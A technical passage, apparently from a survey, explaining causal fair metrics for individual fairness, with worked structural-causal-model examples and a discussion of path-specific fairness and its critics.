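Moving from $A = 0$ to $A = 1$ changes $(A, E, I)$ by $(1, 1, 1)$ for a person with $U_E = 0$, by $(1, 1, 3)$ for someone with $U_E = 1$, and by $(1, 1, 5)$ for someone with $U_E = 2$. These changes point in different directions, so a metric that ignores only $(1, 1, 1)$ still places the twins with $U_E = 1$ about 1.6 apart and those with $U_E = 2$ about 3.3 apart. The adversary therefore incurs a transport cost when it moves one of these people to their twin, and the cost is highest for the people whose income the attribute affects most.

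Adding $(1, 1, 3)$ as another sensitive direction puts all twins at distance zero, since every change of the form $(1, 1, k)$ lies in the plane that the two directions span. But that plane also contains $(0, 0, 1)$, a change in income alone. Two people with the same attribute and education but very different incomes would then also be at distance zero, and the model would have to ignore income. A linear subspace therefore either leaves out some twins or includes differences that belong to the individual.

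Ehyaei and colleagues accordingly describe the earlier DRO work on individual fairness as limited to linear SCMs. A nonlinear change of coordinates can remove this limit. Yurochkin and colleagues allow for one by measuring distance between transformed features $\varphi(x)$ instead of $x$, but they take the transformation as given. In their paper on causal fair metrics, Ehyaei and colleagues criticize later work on learning such metrics for also assuming a known transformation and not explaining how it relates to a causal model. In the education example, the transformation comes from the structural equations. Subtracting the contribution of each variable's causes gives $U_E = E - A$ and $U_I = I - E^2$, and in the coordinates $(A, U_E, U_I)$ all twins differ only in $A$.

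## Building the metric from a known causal model

The gender, education and income model of Ehyaei and colleagues, described in the Background, shows why a fair distance should compare people's noise terms instead of their features. Its equations are

$$G := U_G, \qquad E := G + U_E, \qquad I := G + 2E + U_I,$$

where $G$ is 1 for men and 0 for women. Being a man adds one unit to education and three units to income, one directly and two through education. The table starts from the same man as before, with education 1 and income 1. Feature distance is the sum of the absolute differences in education and income, and noise distance is the same sum for $U_E$ and $U_I$.

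| Compared with | Education, income | Feature distance | Noise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same man with 0.05 more academic talent | 1.05, 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| His twin, a woman | 0, −2 | 4 | 0 |
| A woman with his education and income | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |

Feature distance puts both the more talented man and the twin outside the similarity limit of 0.1, and the woman with the same education and income at distance zero. Yet under this model she overcame a disadvantage that the man she is compared with did not face, and both of her noise terms are one unit higher than his.

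Euclidean distance leads to the same conclusions, giving 0.11 for the change in talent and 3.2 for the twins. Rescaling the features doesn't help either, because the twins differ in education, and any distance that separates different levels of education will also separate them.

### Two defining properties

Ehyaei and colleagues define a causal fair metric as a function $d$ that assigns every pair of people a nonnegative number, possibly infinite, and has two properties:

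- Twin property: $d(v, \ddot v_a) = 0$ for every person $v$ and every value $a$ of the protected attribute, where $\ddot v_a$ is the person's twin with that value.
- Continuity property: for every person $v$ and every tolerance $\epsilon > 0$, there is a size $\eta > 0$ such that any shift intervention no larger than $\eta$ on the other features produces a person less than $\epsilon$ away from $v$.

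The continuity property excludes, for example, a function that is 0 between twins and 1 between all other pairs. That function would put the man in the table at distance 1 from a version of himself with more talent, however small the difference.

A function that is zero everywhere has both properties, but it would require an individually fair model to treat everyone alike. In their paper on causal fair metrics, Ehyaei and colleagues avoid this by requiring the distance to be zero only between twins. The metrics used in practice also meet this requirement because they apply a norm to the differences in noise terms, and a norm is zero only when every difference is zero.

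### From features to distance

For an additive noise model with known equations, the metric takes four steps:

1. Recover the noise term of every feature except the protected attribute by subtracting what its causes contribute: $U_i = V_i - f_i(V_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})$.
2. Place the protected attribute, as observed, next to these noise terms. The result is the person's position in the semi-latent space, $g(v) = (a, u)$.
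3. Drop the protected attribute $a$.
4. Apply a norm to the difference between two people's remaining coordinates: $d(v, v') = \|u - u'\|$.

The map $g$ is invertible because running the equations in causal order rebuilds the features from $a$ and $u$. Running them with $a'$ in place of $a$ gives the twin with attribute $a'$, which is $g^{-1}(a', u)$. When the noise is additive, the analyst recovers $u$ by subtraction, but some other models also allow exact recovery. In a location-scale model, for instance, the causes also determine the scale of the noise, so the analyst subtracts and then divides.

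One of the test models in the paper on causal fair metrics has three variables:

$$A := U_A, \qquad X_1 := 2A + U_1, \qquad X_2 := A - X_1 + U_2.$$

The protected attribute $A$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ follow standard normal distributions. The person $(1, 2, -1)$ has noise terms $U_1 = 2 - 2 = 0$ and $U_2 = -1 - 1 + 2 = 0$, so their semi-latent position is $(1, 0, 0)$. Setting $A$ to 0 and rerunning the equations gives the twin $(0, 0, 0)$. The Euclidean distance between them in $(X_1, X_2)$ is $\sqrt 5$, or about 2.2, and the causal distance is 0.

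Changing only the attribute field gives $(0, 2, -1)$ instead. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are unchanged, so the Euclidean distance in those features is 0. But the noise terms are now 2 and 1, so the causal distance is $\sqrt 5$, and the two distances are swapped relative to the previous example.

With the Euclidean norm on the noise terms, the distance between any two people in this model is

$$d(v,v')^2 = (\Delta X_1 - 2\Delta A)^2 + (\Delta X_2 + \Delta X_1 - \Delta A)^2,$$

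where $\Delta$ marks the difference between them. In matrix form, with the differences in the order $(A, X_1, X_2)$,

$$d(v,v')^2 = \Delta v^\top \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -3 & -1 \\ -3 & 2 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \Delta v.$$

Multiplying this matrix by $(1, 2, -1)$ gives zero, and twins in this model always differ by that vector or its negative. The metric therefore has the same general form as SenSR's, but the structural equations determine which direction to ignore and how to weight the others, which SenSR would weight equally.

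### Why the metric must compare noise terms

Ehyaei and colleagues prove that every function built from the noise terms by these four steps is a causal fair metric, and that every causal fair metric that satisfies the triangle inequality has this form.

Let $d_U(u, u')$ be any dissimilarity between noise terms that is zero when $u = u'$ and continuous there, such as a norm of the difference. We define $d(v, v') = d_U(u, u')$, where $u$ and $u'$ are the noise terms of $v$ and $v'$. The proof then consists of checking that $d$ has the two properties.

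A person and their twin have the same $u$, so their distance is $d_U(u, u) = 0$, which is the twin property. For continuity, a shift intervention adds $t$ to the equations of the unprotected features. In an additive noise model, this has the same effect as adding each $t_i$ to the corresponding noise term, so the new person has noise terms $u + t$, and the distance $d_U(u, u + t)$ is small when $t$ is small. The shift may also change the protected attribute if any of the shifted features cause it, but the metric does not depend on that coordinate. This direction of the proof does not use the triangle inequality.

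The other direction starts from a causal fair metric $d$ about which nothing else is known except that it satisfies the triangle inequality. Write people by their semi-latent positions, and pick any reference value $a_0$ of the protected attribute. The route from $(a, u)$ to $(a', u')$ can pass through two people who have the reference value:

$$d\big((a,u),(a',u')\big) \le d\big((a,u),(a_0,u)\big) + d\big((a_0,u),(a_0,u')\big) + d\big((a_0,u'),(a',u')\big).$$

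The first and last terms on the right are distances between twins, which are zero, so the distance between the original pair is at most the distance between their counterparts at $a_0$. Swapping the roles of the two pairs gives the reverse inequality, so the two distances are equal. Since this holds for every $a$ and $a'$, the distance depends only on $u$ and $u'$. We can write it as $d_U(u, u')$, which is the required form. The continuity property of $d$ makes $d_U$ continuous where its two arguments coincide.

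An invented function shows what can happen without the triangle inequality. Suppose that there is one noise term, that the attribute has no causes, and that

$$d = |u - u'|\,(1 + |a - a'|).$$

This distance is zero between twins and changes continuously with the noise term, but it depends on the attribute. Two people whose noise terms differ by 1 are at distance 1 if they belong to the same group and at distance 2 if they don't. The triangle inequality fails because the direct path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ has length 2, while the path through the twin $(1, 0)$ has length 1.

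The transport cost may violate the triangle inequality because Wasserstein DRO raises the distance to a power $p$. Squared distances, for instance, violate it. This is not a problem, since the cost still depends only on $u$ and $u'$.

### When the protected attribute has causes

In the examples so far, nothing in the model causes the protected attribute. Modelers usually treat sex and race this way, but marital status, which US lending law protects, depends on age. An obvious metric would use the plain noise space, in which every variable, including the attribute, gives way to its noise term. This fails when the attribute has causes, as Ehyaei and colleagues show with a small example:

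$$V_1 := 2U_1 - 1, \qquad V_2 := V_1 U_2.$$

Each noise term is 0 or 1, and $V_2$ is the protected attribute. The model can generate only four kinds of people: $(-1, 0)$, $(-1, -1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Setting $V_2$ to $-1$ for the person $(1, 1)$ gives the twin $(1, -1)$, which the model cannot generate. Solving the second equation for the twin's noise term gives $U_2 = -1$, which is not allowed, so the plain noise space contains no point for the twin. Adding such a point would not be enough, because the person and the twin would then have $U_2$ values of $1$ and $-1$, and an ordinary distance between them would be 2.

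The semi-latent space keeps the value of $V_2$, so the twins have the same $U_1$ and differ only in $V_2$, which the metric drops. Ehyaei and colleagues replace the original causal model with a "parent-free" one, which deletes the arrows into the protected attribute, making it a source, and leaves the other equations unchanged. The metric must cover everyone this second model can generate, including people who could arise only through an intervention.

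The two models also respond differently to a change in one of the attribute's causes. Suppose $Z := U_Z$, $A := 0.5Z + U_A$ and $X := A + U_X$. In the original model, raising $U_Z$ by 1 raises $Z$ by 1 and both $A$ and $X$ by 0.5. The parent-free model holds $A$ fixed, so only $Z$ changes. The two resulting people are twins and are equally far from the starting point. The parent-free model is easier to work with because the adversary's changes to the attribute and to the noise terms no longer interfere with each other.

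This convenience depends on treating the protected attribute as independent of its causes, although the two are dependent in the data. Ehyaei and colleagues justify this by treating each value as the result of an intervention. If the attribute is marital status, the adversary can then turn an 18-year-old applicant into a widow at zero transport cost. Hardly any real applicants are widowed at 18, but robust training must still limit the model's errors on them.

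### Norm and scale

The causal model determines which people are at distance zero, but the distances between everyone else also depend on the norm. Suppose two people's noise terms differ by 0.06 in each of two features. Their distance is 0.12 if the norm adds the differences, 0.085 if it is Euclidean and 0.06 if it takes the largest difference. With a similarity limit of 0.1, they are dissimilar under the first norm and similar under the other two.

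Scaling matters just as much. If one noise term is in years of education and another in dollars of income, an unweighted norm counts a year the same as a dollar. Dividing each term by a standard deviation removes the units, but the result depends on which standard deviation is used. In the gender, education and income model, both noise terms have a standard deviation of 1, so dividing by those changes nothing. If the analyst standardizes the features first, as is common, the divisors are the standard deviations of education and income, about 1.1 and 2.7. A unit of academic talent then counts about 2.4 times as much as a unit of earning talent, only because income has more causes in the model and therefore varies more.

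A low weight on a noise term lets the adversary change it by a larger amount, so the model learns to depend on it less. At a weight of zero, the adversary can change the term freely, just like the protected attribute. Raising the weight has the opposite effect. Ehyaei and colleagues' results also cover a more general class of functions than norms. These functions can assign infinite cost to some changes, which prevents the adversary from making them.

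Using a norm also means assuming that a given difference counts equally everywhere on the scale. In the college example from the Background, the gap between noise terms of 0 and 1 would matter as much as the gap between 9 and 10. A lender might disagree if only differences in the lower range helped it predict repayment.

The causal model simplifies the choice of metric, which individual fairness leaves open. Dwork and colleagues expected comparisons between members of different groups to be the hard part of designing a metric. Under a causal fair metric, the distance from a man to a woman equals the distance from his female counterfactual twin to her, so the comparison is between two women. Someone must still decide how to weigh the remaining differences. In their paper on causal fair metrics, Ehyaei and colleagues assume that domain experts will supply a distance for each noise term. A formula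 such as the square root of the sum of squares can then combine these distances.

### One ball around each twin

The set of people within distance $r$ of a person $v$ has a simple shape. Let $v$ have semi-latent position $(a, u)$. Another person at $(a', u')$ is within $r$ if $\|u - u'\| \le r$, whatever the value of $a'$. Now sort these people by their attribute. Those with the value $s$ share it with the twin $\ddot v_s$, at $(s, u)$, and their noise terms differ from the twin's by at most $r$. They therefore form an ordinary ball around that twin, inside which the attribute stays fixed. The full set is the union of these balls:

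$$B_r(v) = \bigcup_{s} B_r^{\text{fixed}}(\ddot v_s).$$

All of a person's twins have the same $B_r$, which contains only the twins when $r$ is zero. If the attribute is continuous, the union is taken over infinitely many twins. In a linear model, Ehyaei and colleagues picture $B_r$ as a cylinder whose axis is the line of twins.

In the three-variable model, the person $(1, 2, -1)$ has one ball around $(2, -1)$ in group 1 and another around $(0, 0)$ in group 0. With $r = 0.1$ and the Euclidean norm, both are circles in the noise coordinates but ellipses in the features $(X_1, X_2)$, reaching about 0.16 from the center in the longest direction and 0.06 in the shortest. The ellipses are tilted because a higher $X_1$ lowers $X_2$. In group 1, the point $(2.05, -1.05)$ has a higher $X_1$ and a lower $X_2$ than the center, consistent with this effect, and its causal distance from the center is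 0.05. The point $(2.05, -0.95)$ has higher values of both features and is at causal distance 0.11, outside the ball, although both points have the same Euclidean distance from the center.

In nonlinear models, the balls around two twins can have different shapes. Ehyaei and colleagues' nonlinear test model has $X_1 := 2A^2 + U_1$ and $X_2 := A - X_1^2 + U_2$. For a person whose noise terms are both zero, raising $U_1$ by 0.05 lowers $X_2$ by 0.0025 in group 0 and by about 0.20 in group 1. The causal distance is 0.05 in both cases. A cap on changes in $X_2$ could therefore permit the change in group 0 but forbid it in group 1.

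A positive transport cost on the attribute shrinks some of the balls. Ehyaei and colleagues derive the size for the Euclidean combination in their paper on causal adversarial perturbations: moving to a category at distance $s$ leaves a radius of $\sqrt{r^2 - s^2}$ for the continuous features. If an insurer's metric puts teenagers at distance 0.3 from people over 30, and $r$ is 0.5, the ball in the other age group has a radius of 0.4. Categories more than 0.5 away have no ball. For the same reason, perturbations within a small enough $r$ never change an unprotected category, such as the applicant's region, as long as all its values are a positive distance apart.

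The causal distance between populations also depends only on noise terms and labels. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that the optimal transport cost is the same between features as between semi-latent positions. Since the cost of a move does not depend on the attribute, a population of men and women is at distance zero from a population of only women if both have the same joint distribution of noise terms and labels.

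### How the construction developed

Without a protected attribute, the union contains a single ball. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021) introduced this ball in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* to study algorithmic recourse, which tells people how to reverse an unfavorable decision. For example, a lender might promise a loan to an applicant who raises their savings by a certain amount. If the applicant's working hours fall slightly in the meantime, the classifier may still reject them after they have saved the money. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, an arbitrarily small change in the person can make the recommendation that requires the least effort fail.

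They therefore looked for recommendations that work for everyone similar to the applicant, and they needed a definition of "similar". Their "counterfactual neighborhood" contains every person who could result from a small shift intervention:

$$B(x) = \{\mathrm{CF}(x, t) : \|t\| \le \epsilon\},$$

where $\mathrm{CF}(x,t)$ is the counterfactual version of $x$ after a shift of $t$. In their example, savings equal income plus noise, so the neighborhood stretches toward people whose income and savings are both higher or both lower. An ordinary ball would include just as many people with higher income and lower savings, whom the causal model makes less likely. The construction gives no special role to race or sex, so a person's twin can lie far outside the neighborhood.

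According to Ehyaei and colleagues, the next step came from Ehyaei, Karimi and colleagues (2023). *Robustness Implies Fairness in Causal Algorithmic Recourse* introduced a distance that can be zero between different values of the protected attribute. That approach needed assumptions about every categorical feature. The paper on causal adversarial perturbations reduced these to assumptions about the protected attribute alone and introduced the semi-latent space to handle attributes that have causes. It built a metric for additive noise models but did not show which other metrics would serve the same purpose.

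The paper on causal fair metrics added the defining properties and the representation result. It also extended the idea of a small change beyond additive noise by adding $t_i$ to the noise term inside the equation, $V_i := f_i(V_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}, U_i + t_i)$, rather than to the finished equation. This definition makes sense in any SCM. Ehyaei and colleagues then used the metric as a transport cost in their work on causally fair DRO, which returned to additive noise models. They also treated the triangle inequality separately, whereas the earlier paper had included it in its notion of a metric.

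### Causal costs and causal constraints

An optimal transport problem specifies a cost for each move and a set of allowed transport plans. A causal fair metric changes the cost function and lets the adversary choose any plan within its budget. The term "causal optimal transport" usually refers to a different approach, which restricts the allowed plans and often keeps an ordinary cost function.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*, impose one such restriction on decisions like that of a newsvendor who chooses how much stock to order after seeing the weather but before knowing the demand. Let $\hat X$ and $\hat Y$ be the recorded weather and demand, and $X$ the weather after the adversary's change. Zhang and Wang require $X$ to be independent of $\hat Y$ given $\hat X$, so the adversary can alter the weather record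 but can't base the change on the recorded demand. The transport cost uses the ordinary distances in weather and demand, each raised to a power $p$.

Zhang and Wang also add an entropy term, which spreads the worst-case distribution over a continuous range. Without it, that distribution is usually concentrated on isolated points, although real demand varies more smoothly. They call the result causal Sinkhorn DRO and apply it to the newsvendor problem, inventory with substitute products and portfolio selection, none of which involves a protected attribute.

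*Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) restricts the adversary further. The adversary must move each noise term independently of the others and then rebuild the features with the original structural equations, so every population it can create follows the same equations as the real one and differs only in how the noise terms are distributed. Earlier methods preserved only the causal graph, which shows what causes what but not how strongly. Under those methods, the adversary could create a population in which age has a large effect on education even if the real effect is almost zero.

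Ehyaei and colleagues prove that their set of populations lies inside the graph-only set, which lies inside the ordinary Wasserstein ball. They compared the first two sets in a simulated model with two variables, age and education, where education is a multiple of age plus noise. When the loss was the squared difference between the variables, its worst-case average was 5.5% higher under the graph-only restriction than under theirs at a radius of 0.1, and 29.6% higher at 0.4. When the loss was the sum of the variables, the excess was only about 1% even at 0.4, so the benefit of their smaller set depends heavily on the loss.

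The restriction also lets the radius shrink faster as data grows. The radius should be large enough for the ball to contain the true population. When each noise term is a single number and $p = 1$, the necessary radius shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the number of data points. For the ordinary ball, it shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/d}$ for $d$ features. With ten features, halving the radius takes about four times as much data with the restriction and about a thousand times as much without it.

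Restrictions of this kind keep the adversary from choosing impossible populations, but they do not make the model fair. Structural causal optimal transport still assigns a positive transport cost to changing any noise term, including that of a protected attribute, so twins remain some distance apart. Removing transport plans can only weaken the adversary, so if training with a finite transport cost on the attribute fails to rule out a discriminatory model, adding a causal restriction will not rule it out either.

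In principle, a lender could both use a causal fair metric and restrict the transport plans. Ehyaei and colleagues leave the relation between the two approaches to future work, but a simple case shows that they can conflict. Suppose that every applicant would repay, and that a single noise term $U$, independent of group membership, is positive for half of them and negative for the rest. A lender approves members of group 0 with a positive $U$ and members of group 1 with a negative $U$. It wrongly rejects half the applicants, and every applicant would get the opposite decision in the other group. With a causal fair metric and no restriction on plans, the adversary switches the group of each approved applicant at zero transport cost, and the error rate rises to 100%. Under the structural restriction, it must switch groups without regard to $U$, and the error rate stays at 50% however many applicants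 it switches.

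## Deciding which effects of the protected attribute to discount

The basic causal fair metric discounts every difference that the protected attribute causes, whether directly or through other variables. A causal model describes what the attribute affects, but it can't justify discounting all of those effects. Someone still has to judge which ones should count when comparing two people.

Graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s are the standard example. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, recount that the university accepted 44% of male applicants but only 35% of women. The gap arose because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. Within departments it vanished, and women sometimes did slightly better than men. If sex affects the choice of department, a woman who applied to a crowded department may have a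 male twin who applied to a less crowded one. The basic metric puts them at distance zero, so a fair model must give them the same chance of admission. Unless the model ignores how crowded departments are, it has to favor women over men within each department.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, regard the effect through department choice as "not unfair" and would leave it in place. Someone who thinks hostile teaching keeps women out of certain departments could accept the same causal model but reasonably disagree and want a different metric.

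### One applicant and five possible twins

A disability that affects a skill the job requires makes the choice harder, because one attribute can have both acceptable and unacceptable effects. Consider an invented factory that hires inspectors to spot small defects. Let $A$ be 1 for applicants with a visual impairment, $T$ the years of training, and $K$ the score on an inspection test:

$$T := 4 - 2A + U_T, \qquad K := 10 + 3T - 5A + U_K.$$

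Impaired applicants have two years less training because the courses were inaccessible. Each year of training adds three points to the test score, and the impairment itself lowers the score by five. The total effect of the impairment is therefore −11 points, six of them through training.

Take an impaired applicant with two years of training and a score of 12, written $(1, 2, 12)$. The noise terms are $U_T = 0$ and $U_K = 1$. The applicant's twin depends on which effects the factory discounts:

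| Effects discounted | Twin | What the metric compares | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $(0, 4, 23)$ | $U_T$ and $U_K$ | 11 |
| Only the direct effect on the decision | $(0, 2, 12)$ | $T$ and $K$ | 0 |
| All except the impairment's own effect on skill | $(0, 4, 18)$ | $U_T$ and $K - 3T$ | 6 |
| All except those through training | $(0, 2, 17)$ | $T$ and $U_K$ | 5 |
| All except those through skill | $(0, 4, 12)$ | $U_T$ and $K$ | 0 |

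The last column gives the number of points that a model scoring applicants on skill alone would have to add to impaired applicants' scores so that twins score equally. Most people would probably choose the third policy, which compensates for the inaccessible courses but lets the factory consider how well an applicant can see.

An effect discounted in the metric can still affect how well someone does the job. Suppose the job requires a score of 15. The applicant can't do it yet, but the twins with 17, 18 and 23 points could. Causally fair DRO keeps the applicant's label fixed, so it would train the model on those twins labeled as people who fail at the job. The more real differences in ability the factory discounts, the more often this mislabeling happens and the more accuracy the factory should expect to lose.

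### Only the direct effect

The narrowest policy changes only the attribute field in the record. The distance is then ordinary feature distance without the attribute, which amounts to the "fairness through blindness" described in the Background.

This policy has some support in law. Lily Hu recounts in the magazine Phenomenal World (2019) that Judea Pearl cites an employment case, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which the court asked whether the employer would have treated an employee of another race the same way, all else being equal. Pearl therefore treats the direct effect as the legal meaning of discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this incomplete at best, since Title VII, the main US statute on employment discrimination, also covers decisions in which race or sex was one motivating factor among several.

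### Chosen paths

Path-specific fairness discounts the attribute's influence along some causal paths and allows it along others. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives the general method, which goes through the variables in causal order and passes the attribute's new value along the discounted paths and the person's actual value along the rest. Discounting every path gives counterfactual fairness.

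For the factory's third policy, the prediction for the twin is

$$\hat Y\big(a',\; T(a'),\; K(a, T(a'))\big).$$

The new value $a'$ affects the decision directly and through training. The skill equation uses the new amount of training, $4$ years, but the old value $a$ of the impairment, so skill is $10 + 12 - 5 + 1 = 18$ points.

Chiappa and Gillam correct features in this way before making a decision. They follow the three counterfactual steps from the Background, but set the attribute to a baseline value only along the unfair links. They designed the method partly to avoid a weakness in earlier work by Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser, whose predictor averages over every feature that the attribute affects along an unfair path. In the factory, that predictor would give all impaired applicants the same score, however much training or skill they had. Chiappa and Gillam's correction keeps these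 individual differences and removes only the effect of the unfair link.

The same idea gives a distance. In a linear model, we subtract from each feature what its causes contribute, except for what the attribute contributes through an allowed link, and then apply a norm to the differences in what is left. For skill this leaves $K - 3T$, which equals $10 - 5A + U_K$, so the five points remain part of the comparison. The adversary can move the applicant to $(0, 4, 18)$ at zero transport cost, but moving them to $(0, 4, 23)$ has a transport cost of 5. This is not a causal fair metric as Ehyaei and colleagues define it, because their definition requires the distance between a person and their full twin to be zero. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) suggests using such quantities more directly, by extracting the fair components and training any predictor on them alone.

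The construction fails when an allowed effect interacts with a discounted one. Suppose that a year of training adds three points for unimpaired applicants but only two for impaired ones, so that $K := 10 + (3 - A)T + U_K$. An applicant at $(1, 2, 14)$ has the path-specific twin $(0, 4, 18)$. Applying the same rule to the twin gives $(1, 2, 12)$, and each further round trip loses another two points. If a metric put every such pair at distance zero, the triangle inequality would also put scores of 14, 12 and 10 at distance zero from one another, so the model could not use those differences in skill. The factory could instead measure the cost of a move only from the applicant's original record. That cost would be asymmetric and might violate the triangle inequality, but the general duality theorem from the Background requires neither property.

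### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, label variables instead of judging every path separately, which they note is tedious. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, such as department choice at Berkeley. Under what they call the skeptic viewpoint, every path from the attribute to the decision counts as discrimination unless it passes through a resolving variable. Under their benevolent viewpoint, a path is acceptable unless it passes through a variable labeled as a proxy, such as a person's name.

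Declaring whole variables resolving gives less control than choosing individual paths. If the factory declares skill resolving because the job requires it, it also accepts the six points that applicants lost through inaccessible courses, since that path runs through skill too, and the twin is $(0, 4, 12)$. If it declares training resolving, the twin is $(0, 2, 17)$. No choice of resolving variables gives the twin at $(0, 4, 18)$.

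As with counterfactual fairness, the model may need the protected attribute as an input. With training as the resolving variable, the score $K + 5A$ removes only the unresolved effect. Kilbertus and colleagues show that a linear model that can't use $A$ has no principled way to make that correction except to drop skill, which also discards the accepted influence of training on skill.

### Protecting some values only

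In their work on causal adversarial perturbations, Ehyaei and colleagues define a "partially protected" attribute, which lets the user select pairs of values to discount instead of paths. The factory could put "no impairment" and "hearing impairment" at distance zero, since inspectors don't need to hear, and "visual impairment" at distance 0.5 from both. The twins stay the same, but some are now a nonzero distance away.

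Zero distance is transitive because a pseudometric satisfies the triangle inequality. If an insurer puts 30-year-olds at distance zero from 40-year-olds, and 40-year-olds at distance zero from 50-year-olds, then 30-year-olds are also at distance zero from 50-year-olds. An insurer that is willing to overlook each small age difference but not the full range must therefore assign a positive distance to every small difference.

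The distance added by switching the protected attribute is also fixed. A visually impaired applicant is 0.5 away from the full twin whether the impairment lowers the test score by five points or fifty, because the rest of the metric still compares only noise terms. Partial protection can therefore add distance when the adversary switches the attribute, but it can't separate the effect of poor sight from that of inaccessible courses. To do that, the factory has to distinguish causal paths.

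### Several attributes, and attributes with causes

With several protected attributes, Ehyaei and colleagues keep all of them as observed in the semi-latent space, replace any combination of them, and rebuild the other features. With two sexes, five racial categories and two disability statuses, each person has 20 twins, counting the person. Checking one attribute at a time would be enough if a model treated twins exactly alike, because switching both race and sex is the same as switching one and then the other. Real models treat twins only approximately alike, and small differences can add up. If changing race lowers a score by three points and changing sex lowers it by another three, changing both may lower it by six.

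One protected attribute may also cause another, as age causes disability. If only age is protected, disability is a downstream feature, and an older twin's disability status has to be recomputed. If both are protected, the metric removes the arrow between them, and the adversary can change either one freely without changing the other. The choice of which paths to discount can also differ by attribute. The factory might allow poor sight to affect the skill comparison but still discount any effect of sex on the skill score.

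Causes outside the protected set raise a different problem. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, model risk scores for criminal defendants with birthplace as a cause of both race and the score. They separate the direct and indirect effects of race from a "spurious" effect,

$$\Pr(y_{a_0} \mid a_1) - \Pr(y_{a_0} \mid a_0),$$

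where $y_{a_0}$ is the event that a person would receive score $y$ after an intervention set their race to $a_0$. The formula compares people who are actually of race $a_1$ with people who are actually of race $a_0$, after giving both the same race. Any remaining difference comes from shared causes such as birthplace. In the COMPAS data, Rho and colleagues found a positive spurious effect when comparing African Americans with everyone else.

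A metric that protects only race does not discount differences in birthplace. Birthplace is a cause of race in the causal model, so changing a person's race leaves it unchanged, and counterfactual twins have the same birthplace. A risk model could therefore score defendants by birthplace and give one race consistently higher scores, yet still give every pair of twins the same score. An analyst who objects to this can protect birthplace too, but the risk model then loses any other predictive information that birthplace carries.

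### A method built around a declared policy

In *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026) have users declare which effects of the protected attribute are acceptable, then train a model to respect that declaration. The declaration sorts features into those that the protected attribute doesn't affect, permitted mediators, and impermissible proxies. Their stated aim is to penalize the attribute's influence along disallowed paths and preserve it along legitimate ones. They work in vertical federated learning, where parties such as a bank, an employer and a credit bureau hold different facts about the same applicants and train one model without pooling their data.

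Wasif and colleagues instead use a generator to edit each person's permitted mediators to fit another value of the protected attribute, leaving the proxies unchanged. Training then penalizes any difference between the predictions before and after the edit. In the factory, with skill as a permitted mediator and training as a proxy, the edit would change the applicant's test score but not their two years of training. The penalty would therefore discourage the model from using skill, which is the acceptable path. Wasif and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they describe their goal as stable decisions under permitted edits. A penalty on disallowed paths would compare the applicant with the twin at $(0, 4, 18)$.

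Their edits never touch proxies, so a model that relied entirely on proxies would score 0% on their main measure, the share of decisions that the edits change. On German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants with age as the protected attribute, that share was 0.09%, against 0.68% for the best competing method, while accuracy was 72.2% against 73.5%. On a heart-disease dataset, the share fell from 9.1% to 2.1%, and accuracy was higher than that of every competitor. The protection against proxies comes from a second network, which is trained to recover the protected attribute from the features while the encoders are trained to prevent this. An attacker who tried to infer age from the trained model's internal representations succeeded 57.9% of the time, compared with about 62% for the other methods, a modest gain.

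Wasif and colleagues stress that their method enforces a policy but doesn't decide what is permissible. In their experiments, however, they ranked features by a statistical score, then treated the top 60% as affected by the attribute and the top half of those as proxies. Using fixed percentages leaves no room for a judgment about whether skill or training should count.

### The objection that race and sex are not separable causes

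All the twins so far depend on replacing the equation for the protected attribute and keeping the other equations intact. This requires modularity, the assumption that each equation describes a separate mechanism that could change without disturbing the rest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex violates this assumption. An arrow from sex to department choice represents sex as a trait that exists apart from its social effects. In their view, many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. If so, sex cannot be switched on its own, and an applicant has no well-defined twin.

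Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, adds that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates an action. Showing that race made a difference to a decision therefore isn't enough to show that the decision was discriminatory. That also requires an account of the social practices that make up race, and a moral theory of what is fair given those practices. Kohler-Hausmann distinguishes this objection from the familiar one that nobody can manipulate a person's race, and hers goes further. Researchers can estimate the effects of smoking even though they can't assign people to smoke, so the inability to manipulate a cause doesn't always prevent them from estimating its effects.

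In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019), Hu applies the objection to path-specific methods. Her example is Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart might be a schoolmate with 3.7, a schoolmate with 3.9 if we adjust for the school's racial gap, or a student at a nearby mostly white school with 3.82 if we adjust for the national gap. If the metric used only grades, it would put Jamal at distance 0.2 from the schoolmate with 3.9 with no adjustment, 0 after adjusting for the school's gap, and 0.08 after adjusting for the national gap. Hu argues that causal facts can't determine which counterpart is right, because each gap is as real as the others. She also asks what causal reasoning contributes if people revise their list of unfair paths until the results match their moral judgments.

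Part of this ambiguity comes, again, from the choice of paths. If race's effect on which school a student attends counts as unfair, the student's counterpart attends the other school, and if it counts as fair, the counterpart attends the same one. But whether to use a national, state or single-year figure for the grade gap depends on which population the equation is meant to describe, and path-specific fairness has no rule for choosing that population. Causal reasoning can't settle whether a path is fair, but it can show what a judgment about one path implies for thousands of applicants whom nobody has considered individually.

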